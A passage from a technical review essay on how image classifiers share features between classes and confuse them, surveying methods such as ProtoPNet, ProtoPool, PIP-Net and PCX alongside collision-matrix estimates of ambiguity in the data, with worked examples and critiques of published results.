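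A prototype can also reveal a shortcut without any comparison between classes. The lecture includes a demonstration by Leap on a tank classifier. The prototype for "tank" showed something grey and cloudy, with no tank. On a photograph of a tank, feature isolation marked the sky and the ground but largely left out the tank. After the classifier received more training on tanks in varied settings, feature isolation marked the tank. The example shows how a developer might use the tool, but a company's demonstration of one chosen fault doesn't show how often the tool finds faults or raises false alarms.

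### Mortarboards and gowns

Tagade and Rumbelow tested whether people could predict errors by looking at prototypes. They chose two ResNet-18 classes, "academic gown" and "mortarboard". The gown's prototype prominently showed a light-skinned face, while the face in the mortarboard's prototype was much weaker. They predicted that the network would recognise gowns more often on people with lighter skin, and that it would tend to misclassify a mortarboard as an academic gown if the picture included a face.

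The test of the first prediction used 50 photographs from the internet for each group of people in gowns, with similar image quality, setting and size. The test of the second compared images of mortarboards with and without faces, and excluded gowns from the images with faces. The last two columns of the table give the average probability of each label.

| Photographs | Correctly labelled | "Mortarboard" | "Academic gown" |
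|---|---|---|---|
| Mortarboard without a face | 92.3% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Mortarboard with a face | 70.5% | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Gown, lighter-skinned person | 72.5% | not given | 0.62 |
| Gown, darker-skinned person | 60% | not given | 0.54 |

Both results went in the predicted direction, but the one for mortarboards is stronger. With 50 photographs in each group, a difference as large as the one for gowns would arise by chance about 19 per cent of the time if skin colour had no effect. The figures are also slightly inconsistent, since 72.5 per cent of 50 is not a whole number. Tagade and Rumbelow found that lighter-skinned people were over-represented in ImageNet's training photographs, which supports their explanation.

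They do not report how many mortarboards they used. If there were 50 in each group, the difference in accuracy would have a p-value of about 0.005. Adding a face raised the probability of "academic gown" by 0.20 but lowered that of "mortarboard" by only 0.10. The other 0.10 came from the remaining 998 classes, whose combined probability fell from 0.18 to 0.08. Faces therefore seem to have increased the network's confidence that the picture had something to do with graduation, but reduced its confidence about which of the two labels was right.

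The photographs may have differed in more than whether they showed a face. A cap on a person's head is often smaller in the picture than a cap on a table, and appears with hair, shoulders and a different background. Hiding the faces in the same photographs would have better tested whether the faces caused the errors.

This experiment did not test the entanglement score. Tagade and Rumbelow formed their hypotheses by looking at the images, and the useful clue was a feature that was strong in one prototype and weak in the other. A score for what the two classes share would have identified the pair, but not necessarily the face. High entanglement between a gown and a cap would also have been unsurprising, and Leap's claim is mainly about surprising cases. The test covers only one pair and has no comparison group of people who tried to predict the errors from ordinary photographs, though someone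 who had seen a few graduation pictures might have made the same prediction.

To test the score, researchers would need to calculate it for many pairs of classes and check whether the high-scoring pairs produced more errors on new data. No one, including Leap, appears to have published such a test. The company's founder, who writes on the forum LessWrong as jessica mary, now describes its work as using interpretability to speed up scientific discovery from data.

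### Baseballs, sharks and noodles

Earlier research gives some support to the idea that unexpected sharing leads to errors. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) mapped the features in InceptionV1. The researchers ran a million photographs through the network and recorded the activations at one random position in each. A program then arranged these lists of activations on a flat map, with similar ones close together, and divided the map into a grid. For each square, the researchers averaged the activations and generated an image to represent the average.

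To compare two classes, they estimated how much each list of activations, h, contributed to the score of each class:

contribution to c = h · ∂score(c)/∂h

They then arranged the images from left to right by the difference between the two contributions. Features that favoured one class appeared on the left, those that favoured the other on the right, and those that supported both about equally near the middle.

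In the comparison between "grey whale" and "great white shark", one of the images for the shark looked like a baseball. The same detector seemed to respond to both the red stitching of a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a picture of a grey whale, the network labelled the picture "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the label changed to "baseball". In other comparisons, a detector for steam locomotives seemed to help the network recognise the air tanks of scuba divers, and noodles counted as evidence for a wok over a frying pan.

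The team tried ten such patches on 1,000 training photographs each. The patches changed the label to the intended class about two-fifths of the time, or about half the time when the team could choose the best size and corner for each photograph. They also tested a patch of random noise to check that the patches were not working just by covering part of the object. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* reports that the noodles succeeded 45 per cent of the time, and that some patches that exploited a detector with two uses succeeded up to 93 per cent of the time.

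The baseball is the sort of surprise that Leap's entanglement score should detect, since sharks and baseballs have no obvious connection. But the first error the baseball caused was a confusion between whales and sharks. An investigator who looked only for sharks labelled "baseball" or baseballs labelled "great white shark" could have missed it. A feature shared by two classes can cause errors on any third class that competes with one of them.

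These results are weak evidence of how often such errors occur in practice. Carter and colleagues selected their examples, tested one network and found that not every comparison led to a working patch. Few photographs of whales contain a baseball, although noodles in a frying pan are ordinary. An atlas also needs at least 100,000 photographs, in the team's experience, so it lacks the main advantage of a prototype. It can show only activations that occur in the sample.

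### Whether the generated images can be trusted

The most serious criticism of feature visualisation comes from Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*. They showed that someone with access to a network can change its generated images almost at will while hardly affecting how it handles photographs. One of their methods replaces a unit that responds to feathers with a small circuit, which works roughly like this:

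output = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

F is the original response to feathers, D is the response of a separate unit that detects doughnuts, and k is a very large number. E comes from an added detector that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a generated image. With a photograph, the first term is zero and the output is F, so the unit works normally. With a generated image, the second term is zero and the output is D. A program meant to generate a feather will therefore produce a doughnut.

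Altering the whole last layer of InceptionV1 in this way gave every class the image of a different one, yet accuracy fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A modified version of the circuit produced an image of the Mona Lisa. Developers checking a network trained in-house have little reason to worry about such tampering, but a regulator who relies on generated images to inspect a company's model does have reason to worry.

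Geirhos and colleagues also found a problem in ordinary networks. If a generated image of a cat shows what the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. In the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers, the generated images resembled photographs of their own class about as little as photographs of other classes. The similarity rose only in the last third. Tagade and Rumbelow later adopted this check, and their prototypes did much better on it in the same network. But Geirhos's team had warned that passing the check does not prove that a method is trustworthy, and Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that they did not address the fooling circuits.

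The third part of the criticism is mathematical, and better images cannot resolve it. A prototype shows where a score is highest but reveals very little about the score elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing the highest and lowest scores and the inputs that produce them is not enough to reliably tell whether a new input will score closer to the highest or the lowest.

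Suppose a second classifier has the same weights for "mortarboard" as the invented one, but for "academic gown" it gives the cap, face and gown weights of 1, 1 and 5 instead of 2, 2 and 3. Both classifiers have the same prototype for "academic gown", with all three features present and a score of 7, and both give it their lowest score, zero, when all three are absent. But for a cap and a face without a gown, the first classifier gives "academic gown" 4 points and gets the label wrong, while the second gives it 2 points and gets the label right. Even a perfect prototype would therefore not show which classifier makes the mistake.

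Tagade and Rumbelow reply that test sets can't offer guarantees either, since two models with identical test results may behave differently on future inputs. They present prototypes as a supplement to testing. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using generated images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis. In the mortarboard experiment, a prototype suggested testing photographs with faces, and those photographs would be evidence of a fault even if the prototype were misleading. A report of entanglement that nobody has checked against real inputs lacks this independent evidence.

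### Searching with words instead of pixels

Recent methods avoid unnatural patterns by using a model that already produces realistic pictures. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) searches for a description instead of an image. The language model BERT fills the blanks in a short sentence, and the image generator Stable Diffusion makes a picture from it. DEXTER uses the classifier's response to adjust the input to BERT, so that later words produce pictures that the classifier scores higher. Another model then describes the pictures and writes a report on what the classifier appears to rely on. The search takes about 10 minutes per class, or about a week for ImageNet's 1,000 classes on one machine.

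In one network, the team looked at the five most active features for the class "dog sled". The generated pictures and descriptions, none of which included a sled, matched the finding of other researchers, who had earlier judged all five features to be spurious.

The team also compared DEXTER's descriptions with prompts containing only the class name. For 15 classes known to depend on spurious features, images generated from the name alone activated the class 43% of the time on average, compared with 63% for DEXTER's descriptions. For 15 classes that depend on the object itself, the rates were 86% with the name alone and 88% with the descriptions. The larger gain for the first group suggests that DEXTER's search found parts of the surroundings that the classifier needed, although results varied widely between classes.

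*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, needs only the classifier's output probabilities and replaces the gradient with two language models. After each picture, the program works out whether the probability of the class is rising and how much further it has to rise. One language model uses this to suggest a change to the description, and the other makes the change. The program keeps the five words that produce the highest probabilities on their own. A search can take up to 1,000 steps of about 15 seconds each, or just over four hours.

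Both teams tested whether the words could help repair a classifier by using them to sort training photographs into groups, then retraining the classifier to do well on the group with the lowest accuracy. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people are men. Another was the landbird and waterbird problem, for which UNBOX found "branch" and "water". The table gives accuracy on the lowest-accuracy group. "Known groups" means the researchers gave the training program the correct groups instead of finding them with words.

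| Method | Blond hair | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.7% | 62.6% |
| Known groups | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| DEXTER | 91.3% | 90.5% |
| UNBOX | 90.0% | 88.6% |

The words were evidently good enough to find the right groups. But researchers had studied both biases for years, and each task has only two classes. Finding an unknown conflation among half a million pairs of classes is much harder.

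Realistic generators also bring back the problem that Olah and colleagues described. If the description includes the word "graduation", Stable Diffusion will probably draw people in caps and gowns, because that is what graduation photographs look like. The generator may therefore add a face that has no effect on the classifier. Carnemolla's team partly addressed this in DEXTER by adding the most prominent cue from each report to the prompt, which increased the classifier's response.

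One measure used to evaluate UNBOX has a related weakness. It scores the five words for each class by their similarity to the class name. UNBOX scored 0.64 for ResNet-50, against 0.47 for DEXTER and 0.03 for random words. But if a classifier recognises dog sleds by snow and dogs, the most faithful description will not mention a sled and will score lower as a result. A high score is therefore reassuring only for classes without this kind of fault.

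Neither DEXTER nor UNBOX was designed to compare pairs of classes. *HiBug2* (2025) does so by asking a language model which combinations of attributes would make one class resemble another and confuse a classifier. The suggestions come from the language model's general knowledge, so they describe likely mistakes rather than the features of a particular network. The program in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) instead experiments on the classifier itself. A language model proposes several explanations for the classifier's biases, writes code to test them, and revises the list after seeing the results. Given the two graduation prototypes, such an agent could propose the face as the cause and then compare the same mortarboards with and without a face.

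## The case for classifiers built from prototypes that classes can share

Developers can use sparse layers, autoencoders or generated images to find what classes have in common in a finished network, but the results depend on the tool as well as the network. Some researchers instead build classifiers whose overlaps can be read directly. These networks compare pieces of a new image with stored fragments of training images, called part-prototypes, and add up the matches to get a score for each class. If classes can share prototypes, the table linking prototypes to classes also lists what the classes share, and a developer can read it before the classifier makes any errors.

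### Comparing patches with stored examples

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the standard design, ProtoPNet, and trained it to identify 200 species of bird. An ordinary image network first reduces the photograph to a 7 × 7 grid, with a list of numbers for each cell. Each prototype is a list of the same length. ProtoPNet measures the squared distance d² between the prototype and every cell, and turns it into a similarity:

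similarity = ln[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

The constant ε keeps the result finite. If ε is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. ProtoPNet keeps the highest similarity in the grid, so a prototype of a head can match a head anywhere in the photograph. An ordinary decision layer uses these similarities as its features. One photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.5 against a head prototype for that species and 4.4 against a wing prototype, and the network identified it correctly.

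During training, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, so people can view each prototype as an image. The design lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points compared with the same networks without prototypes.

ProtoPNet, however, is poorly suited to finding features that classes share, because it gives each species ten prototypes of its own, even when two species look alike. The training also penalises any patch that comes close to another species' prototype. If two warblers both have yellow breasts, the training pushes their prototypes apart or towards details that differ.

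### Merging and pooling

Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, start with a trained ProtoPNet and merge prototypes that respond alike. They compare two prototypes, p and q, by their scores on the training images:

similarity(p, q) = 1 / Σ_x [g(x, p) − g(x, q)]²

Here g(x, p) is the score of prototype p on image x. If p scores 4, 1 and 2 on three images and q scores 3.5, 1 and 2.5, the squared differences add up to 0.5, so the similarity is 1/0.5 = 2. The program deletes one prototype from each of the most similar pairs and gives the other to the deleted prototype's class. One prototype, which represents a belly brighter than the wings, replaced 18 prototypes from 17 species.

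Counting the prototypes that classes share shows which classes are related. In a classifier of car models, the Audi S5 Coupe shared four prototypes with the Audi S5 Convertible and none with the Acura RL Sedan. The researchers asked 57 people which of two pairs of prototypes looked more consistent. Of 285 answers, 195 favoured the pair chosen with this formula and 61 favoured the pair that lay closest together inside the network.

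The formula uses the highest score anywhere in the image, so prototypes of two different things that always appear together, such as a gown and the face above it, could merge. This is a weakness when the goal is to detect conflation.

In *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021), Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues next introduced ProtoPool, which shares prototypes from the start. Its classes draw on a common pool of prototypes, or what *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, calls a shared dictionary. Each class has up to ten slots, and for each slot the network learns a probability for every prototype in the pool. Training gradually concentrates each slot's probability on one prototype and discourages a class from using the same prototype twice. With 202 prototypes, ProtoPool identified 80.3 per cent of the birds, slightly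 more than a ProtoPNet with 1,655 prototypes (79.5 per cent). The prothonotary warbler and Wilson's warbler shared four prototypes, all related to yellow feathers, and each had others of its own for the head and wings.

How much the classes share depends partly on the size of the pool. Two hundred species with ten slots each have 2,000 slots to fill from 202 prototypes, so each prototype would be used by about ten species if every slot were full. Doubling the pool would halve that figure even if the species stayed the same. The number of prototypes two species share is therefore useful only for comparing pairs within one model. Two species that each drew ten prototypes at random would share 0.5 on average, so four is well above chance.

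### PIP-Net's scoring sheet

PIP-Net, from Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023), in *PIP-Net*, is the easiest of these classifiers to read. It has no separate list of numbers for each prototype. Instead, each channel of the network's last grid is a prototype, and the values in each cell add up to 1 across the channels, which encourages the network to assign each patch to just one of them. The highest value in channel d is its presence score, p_d, which lies between 0 (absent) and 1 (present). The score for a class is a weighted sum:

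score(c) = Σ_d w_c,d p_d, with every w_c,d ≥ 0

Because no weight is negative, a prototype linked to two classes is always evidence for both, unlike a shared feature in an ordinary decision layer.

The invented classifier of caps, faces and gowns has this form. If the cap in a photograph has a presence score of 0.9 and the face has 0.8, "mortarboard" gets 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 points and "academic gown" gets 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4. The row of weights for the cap shows that both classes use it, and the column for "academic gown" shows that this class also uses the face. Scores near zero for every class suggest that the photograph shows something unfamiliar. A PIP-Net trained on pets, with a cut-off that accepted 95 per cent of pet photographs, accepted 0.9 per cent of car photographs but 12.9 per cent of bird photographs.

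The training also drives most of the weights to zero, as in the sparse decision layers of Wong and colleagues, but here the features adapt at the same time. In the version that uses a network called ConvNeXt, 99.3 per cent of the weights for birds were zero. With 768 channels and 200 species, that leaves about 1,075 weights. These connect 495 prototypes to the species, so each prototype is connected to about two species on average.

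By the same arithmetic, a classifier of 37 cat and dog breeds had only about 170 non-zero weights for its 172 prototypes (the published percentages are rounded), so nearly every prototype belonged to a single breed. This is probably because equal weights cancel in the margin between two breeds, so training that pushes weights towards zero will remove a prototype that supports both equally, unless it helps to separate them from the other breeds. The classifier still mislabelled 8 per cent of the pets, so having few shared prototypes doesn't guarantee that a classifier can tell its classes apart.

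### Typical and odd predictions in an existing network

Most classifiers in use were not built from prototypes, and retraining them may be impractical. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2024) present PCX, a method that produces a similar summary of an ordinary network. PCX describes each prediction by a list of relevances, ν, which measure how much each neuron in a chosen layer contributed to the class's score. In the penultimate layer, a neuron's relevance is essentially its weight times its activation. For earlier layers, PCX passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons at each step.

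PCX then looks for clusters in the relevances of each class, by fitting a mixture of normal distributions:

p_c(ν) = Σ_i λ_i N(ν; μ_i, Σ_i)

Each cluster i has a centre μ_i, a spread Σ_i and a share λ_i of the class. The centre represents one typical way the network reaches the label, such as by recognising a flamingo standing in water. Dreyer and colleagues call these centres prototypes too, although they are patterns of relevance rather than pieces of an image. If p_c(ν) is very low for a new prediction, the network has reached the label in an unusual way.

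Suppose the typical photograph of an academic gown has relevances of 0 for the cap, 2 for the face and 3 for the gown. When the invented classifier mislabels a person in a cap but no gown as an academic gown, the relevances are 2, 2 and 0. Subtracting the typical values gives +2, 0 and −3, so the prediction relies too much on the cap and too little on the gown. Comparing the mortarboard and gown classes would have missed this problem, because the typical mortarboard, photographed alone, has relevances of 3, 0 and 0, and the cosine between those values and the typical gown's is zero.

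Dreyer's team calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of class centres in the VGG-16 network for the first 20 ImageNet classes. The centres for different fish were similar to each other, as were those for different birds. The brambling and the robin had a similarity of 80 per cent, largely because the network used orange-brown colouring to identify both. It distinguished the brambling by a grey-white spotted texture and the robin by a combination of brown, white and black patches.

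The centres and the odd predictions also exposed faults that no comparison of similar classes would have found. The most characteristic feature of the class "carton" was a Chinese watermark. A cluster of unusual cartons had cats sitting in them, and the network used the cats as evidence for the carton. It also treated blur as evidence for milk cans, ties and a species of duck, because many of the training photographs had low resolution. For this reason, it labelled a blurred photograph unrelated to any of the classes "Windsor tie".

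To test the clusters, the team used PCX to match new images to the right animal in groups of eight related animals. It succeeded 56 to 71 per cent of the time, depending on the network, compared with 28 to 40 per cent when the team used each neuron's highest activation instead of its relevance. Part of this gain may arise because relevance is calculated for one class's score and so already reflects that class's weights. PCX was also good at recognising images from unrelated datasets. In three bird classifiers, it ranked a random unrelated image as odder than a random bird 98 per cent of the time on average, against 92 per cent for a method based on the network's confidence. In classifiers trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a rival method did slightly better than PCX. PCX needs plenty of images per class, because its estimates of the spread become unstable with few.

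*EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) extracts image patches from an existing network without changing its predictions. The method multiplies the features by an invertible matrix U and the decision layer's weights by its inverse, so the two changes cancel. U is trained to make each new feature respond as independently of the others as possible. In their example, the images that most strongly activated a feature looked random before this step and shared a clear theme after it.

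The technique also exposes a problem with counting shared features. Suppose a bus has weights of 1 and 1 on two features, and a lorry has 1 and −1. The first feature is evidence for both. Rotating the features by 45 degrees gives the bus a weight of 1.41 on one new feature and the lorry a weight of 1.41 on the other, so they no longer share a feature. The scores don't change, so the number of shared features depends on how the investigator describes the network.

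### What looks alike to a person

*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of part-prototype models, gives three reasons people call ProtoPNet interpretable: its decision layer is simple, its decisions depend only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. Critics mainly dispute the third reason. The network compares lists of numbers, and two patches with similar lists may not look alike to a person. A shared prototype labelled "yellow feathers" might respond to something else.

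Nauta's team illustrate the problem with cartoons of children who are happy whenever the picture contains a sun or a dog. A network trained only to separate happy children from sad ones can use a single prototype for both the sun and the dog. PIP-Net is meant to prevent this by learning its prototypes before it is trained on labels. It learns to assign matching patches from two altered copies of each photograph to the same prototype, while a second rule stops it from using one prototype for everything.

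To compare the designs, Nauta and colleagues took the ten patches closest to each bird prototype and calculated the fraction that showed the same body part. They call this fraction the prototype's purity.

| Classifier | Prototypes | Accuracy | Purity on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 79.2% | 0.46 |
| ProtoPShare | 400 | 74.7% | 0.43 |
| ProtoPool | 202 | 85.5% | 0.36 |
| PIP-Net (ResNet) | 731 | 82.0% | 0.65 |
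| PIP-Net (ConvNeXt) | 495 | 84.3% | 0.93 |

ProtoPool's accuracy is higher here than the 80.3 per cent above because this version began with a larger network trained on nature photographs. Its low purity matters more than its accuracy for finding conflation, since two species may share a prototype only because it responds to the head of one and the wing of the other. But purity is an imperfect measure, because a prototype for "anything bright blue" would score badly even though people could understand it. Much of PIP-Net's advantage comes from ConvNeXt, as the two bottom rows show.

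A prototype can also look right and have the wrong effect. In *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) trained a network to separate handwritten zeros from other digits. It used four prototypes of whole digits, which a decoder could turn back into pictures. One prototype was clearly a zero, and the twelve test images closest to it were all zeros. Yet the decision layer gave 66 per cent of that prototype's weight to "others". The network was still right 99.83 per cent of the time and labelled all twelve zeros correctly, so the other prototypes must have outweighed this one.

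The experiment is a reason to check a prototype's weights when interpreting its picture, but it is weak evidence against ProtoPNet and its successors. The researchers copied the prototypes from a deeper network and kept them fixed, and nothing in the training tied a prototype's appearance to its class. ProtoPNet, by contrast, takes each prototype from an image of its own class and starts with a positive weight for that class. García-Cuesta and colleagues recommend similar constraints, or an audit that looks for contradictions between pictures and weights.

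Even a pure prototype does not show which property of the patch matters. A picture of a red head could stand for the colour, the shape or the texture. When Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2025) changed the hues in bird photographs for *LucidPPN*, PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9 to 53.0 per cent. Many prototypes that seemed to represent body parts evidently depended on colour.

LucidPPN separates colour from shape. One branch processes a greyscale image, the other processes only the colour of each small region, and the network multiplies their scores. A head that matches a prototype's shape at 0.9 but its colour at 0.1 therefore scores 0.09, and the user can see that the colour failed to match. Changing the images' hues lowered LucidPPN's accuracy from 81.9 to 71.7 per cent. In another test, the team recoloured red Lamborghini Aventadors green and yellow. In 24 cases, LucidPPN classified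 the car correctly while a similar network without separate branches misclassified it as one of two other Lamborghini models that are usually green or yellow. In three cases, LucidPPN made that error and the other network was correct.

The benefit to users was less clear. When shown the prototypes for the two likeliest species, people guessed the network's choice 68 per cent of the time with LucidPPN, 60 per cent with PIP-Net and 70 per cent with the network that did not separate colour. Matching heads with heads and wings with wings probably helped more than separating the colours did. When asked how much colour had mattered, people were right 61 per cent of the time with the separate scores and 50 per cent without them, which is no better than guessing. LucidPPN gives each class its own prototypes, so it has no table of shared ones, but users can still compare two species part by part.

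People can also correct the prototypes. The method in *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) split a prototype that had combined birds' heads and wings. Splitting ten such prototypes raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 without reducing accuracy.

### An untested prediction

Nobody appears to have tested whether pairs of classes with more shared prototypes are confused more often. The ProtoPShare and PCX papers both present maps of similar classes but do not compare these maps with the classifiers' errors. The closest evidence comes from the sparse layers of Wong and colleagues, where pairs of classes with more features in common tended to have higher error rates.

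The test would take little work, because anyone who trains such a classifier already has the table of prototypes and the confusion matrix. For the birds, it would cover 19,900 pairs of species. Researchers would need to repeat it with pools of different sizes and check whether the count predicts errors better than the distance between the classes.

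## Whether shared features amount to conflation

Even if that test showed that a classifier does confuse the species that share the most prototypes, a sceptic could still deny that the sharing is a fault. Cats and dogs both have fur, so a network that recognises both should use the same fur feature for each. A network with separate detectors for cat fur and dog fur would have to learn the same pattern twice, with fewer examples each time.

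Sharing is also hard to avoid. An ImageNet network with 2,048 penultimate features and 1,000 classes would have only about two features per class if classes couldn't share them. With sharing, ten binary features can give each of 1,024 classes a different combination, although each feature then belongs to half the classes. Similarly, *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) points out that two images with opposite labels may have enough else in common to justify a high similarity, such as photographs of a cat and a dog on the same sofa.

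### Networks that benefit from overlap

The best-known evidence for the sceptics comes from Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*. They use "entanglement" for how close images of different classes lie inside a network, compared with images of the same class. To measure it, they imagine picking a neighbour for each image at random, with nearer images more likely to be picked. The soft nearest neighbour loss is high when the neighbour often comes from another class:

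loss = −(1/b) Σ_i ln [ Σ_j exp(−d_ij²/T) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik²/T) ]

Here b is the number of images and d_ij is the distance between the activations of images i and j in a chosen layer. The upper sum covers the other images in i's class, and the lower sum covers every image except i. The temperature, T, sets how quickly an image's influence declines with distance.

Suppose a malamute has two neighbours, another malamute at a squared distance of 1 and a husky at a squared distance of 4. If T is 1, the probability of picking the other malamute is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴), or 0.95, and the loss is 0.05. If the husky were also at a squared distance of 1, the probability would fall to one half and the loss would rise to 0.69. For ten equally common classes with no separation, the loss would be about ln 10, or 2.3.

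Frosst and colleagues tracked this loss while they trained a network on CIFAR-10. In the last block of layers, entanglement fell sharply at first, then rose in every layer except the final one, where it kept falling. They propose that the earlier layers come to represent parts and patterns that several classes share, while the last layer has to separate the classes to make the decision.

They then rewarded networks for entangling the classes in their hidden layers, the layers between the input and the class scores, while still training them to give the right labels. Average accuracy rose from 98.82 to 99.16 per cent on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 90.25 to 91.06 per cent on a similar collection of images of clothing. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 89.71 to 89.90 per cent, averaged over 100 runs. An automatic search on CIFAR-10, in which entanglement could be either rewarded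 or penalised, also settled on a large reward.

These gains are small, and the researchers deliberately left out other methods that prevent overfitting, some of which might have produced the same benefit. The pattern across layers does not always hold either, since entanglement fell in every layer of a small network trained on MNIST. The experiment still counts against treating overlap as a fault in itself, because the classifiers made fewer errors when the researchers increased the overlap on purpose.

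Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, reached a similar conclusion about single units. They scored each unit by how much it favours one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class, and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for trucks and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. Training a network to have less selective units raised its accuracy by over 2 per cent on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, another network lost only about 2 per cent when selectivity fell almost to zero. Training for more selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried. A developer who counted shared units would therefore have given the worst marks to some of the best classifiers.

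### Overlap at different layers

Neither experiment shows that overlap is harmless in the penultimate layer. Leavitt and Morcos did not alter the class scores, and Frosst's team found that the last layer separates the classes even when the others do not. Overlap in an early layer may mean only that images of both classes contain edges and fur, and later layers can still use other features to tell the classes apart. Overlap just before the scores leaves the decision layer with less information for telling the classes apart. DeepInspect combines neurons from the whole network into one distance, so it does not distinguish early overlap from overlap just before the scores.

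More separation is not always better, even at the end of the network. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) found that training methods that separated ImageNet's classes more widely improved accuracy on ImageNet but produced features that worked less well for other tasks. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) traced this poorer transfer to the later layers, which compress each class into a tight cluster. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compared the layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The more tightly a layer clustered each class, the worse its features were for learning new classes (a correlation of −0.60), but the better it distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones (0.77). A developer who removed all overlap might therefore lose features that the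 classifier will need for its next task.

A network can also keep distinctions within a tight cluster of features. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained a network to predict only the pair. The last-layer activations for each pair appeared to collapse into one cluster, but a clustering program that never saw the original labels could still recover all ten classes from the small variation that remained.

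### Likeness, ambiguity and conflation

Two classes can share features because the things they describe are alike, because the input does not determine which class is correct, or because the classifier does not use a difference that the input contains. Malamutes and huskies are alike, but an expert with a good photograph can tell them apart. No classifier can recover which digit the writer meant by a hurried pen stroke halfway between a 4 and a 9. Shared features amount to conflation only when the image contains evidence that distinguishes the classes and the classifier fails to represent or use it.

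Similarity and conflation often occur together. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) tested CLIP on finding pictures of coloured shapes. With colour held fixed, CLIP's most common mistake was to swap pentagons and hexagons. Their similarity explains why CLIP swaps these two shapes rather than circles and stars, but the swaps are still mistakes, since counting the sides is enough to tell the shapes apart.

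### Estimating ambiguity with the collision matrix

A developer who can measure the ambiguity in the data can avoid blaming the classifier for it. Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon (2024), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification via Collisions*, define a class collision as the same input turning up in two classes, as when two patients with identical symptoms have different diseases. Their collision matrix, S, records how often this would happen for each pair:

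S(i, j) = the average of P(label j | x) over inputs x of class i

This is the soft confusion matrix with the true probability of each label in place of the classifier's estimate. An entry of 0.03 means that if an input from class i turned up again, it would have a 3 per cent chance of belonging to class j. With two equally common classes, S(1, 2) ranges from 0, when the classes never produce the same input, to one half, when they are identical.

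The matrix gives the errors of an imaginary classifier that knows the true probabilities and picks its label at random in proportion to them. The best possible classifier makes fewer errors because it always picks the most probable label. If writers mean a certain scrawl as a 4 nine times in ten and as a 9 otherwise, the best classifier always answers "4" and is wrong 10 per cent of the time, while the random one is wrong 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

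Exact repeats almost never occur in real data, so Friedbaum and colleagues estimate the matrix indirectly. They train a second network to look at two inputs and give the probability that they belong to the same class. Averaging its answers over many inputs from classes i and j gives an entry of another matrix:

G(i, j) = Σ_k S(i, k) S(j, k)

For example, if two classes collide 10 per cent of the time, G(1, 2) is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The program then searches for the S that would produce this G. The team proved that only one S produces a given G if S is symmetric and inputs from each class are more likely than not to belong to it.

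On MNIST, the largest estimates were 0.028 for 4 and 9 and 0.014 for 3 and 5, the pairs that people would expect. All the others were below 0.01. The estimates are probably too high, though. Averaged over the digits, the matrix implies that the random-picking classifier would be wrong 3.3 per cent of the time. The best possible classifier must have at least half that error rate, or about 1.7 per cent, yet the entangled networks of Frosst and colleagues were wrong on only 0.84 per cent of the test digits.

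This is probably because the second network also makes mistakes, which the method counts as ambiguity in the data. Friedbaum and colleagues recommend giving the second network much the same design as the classifier. If both networks miss a detail that separates two classes, the matrix will show those classes as impossible to tell apart, and the classifier's conflation will go undetected.

The team also applied the method to four tables of personal data. In one, which records health and habits, the estimated collision rate between people with and without diabetes was 0.338 in both directions. By the paper's formula, the two rates can be equal only if the groups are the same size, but one group contained 76 per cent of the people, so the figure probably describes a balanced version of the data. It still suggests that a classifier that confuses these groups may need better information about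 the patients rather than better features.

The matrix has little to measure for most photographs. Friedbaum and colleagues note that many image collections allow no collisions, because a picture's subject is the same every time someone looks at it. Overlap between malamutes and huskies in clear photographs must then come from likeness, conflation or faulty labels. For classes that can collide, the team suggests extra training on pairs that a classifier confuses despite a low collision rate.

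### Comparing the classifier with a reference

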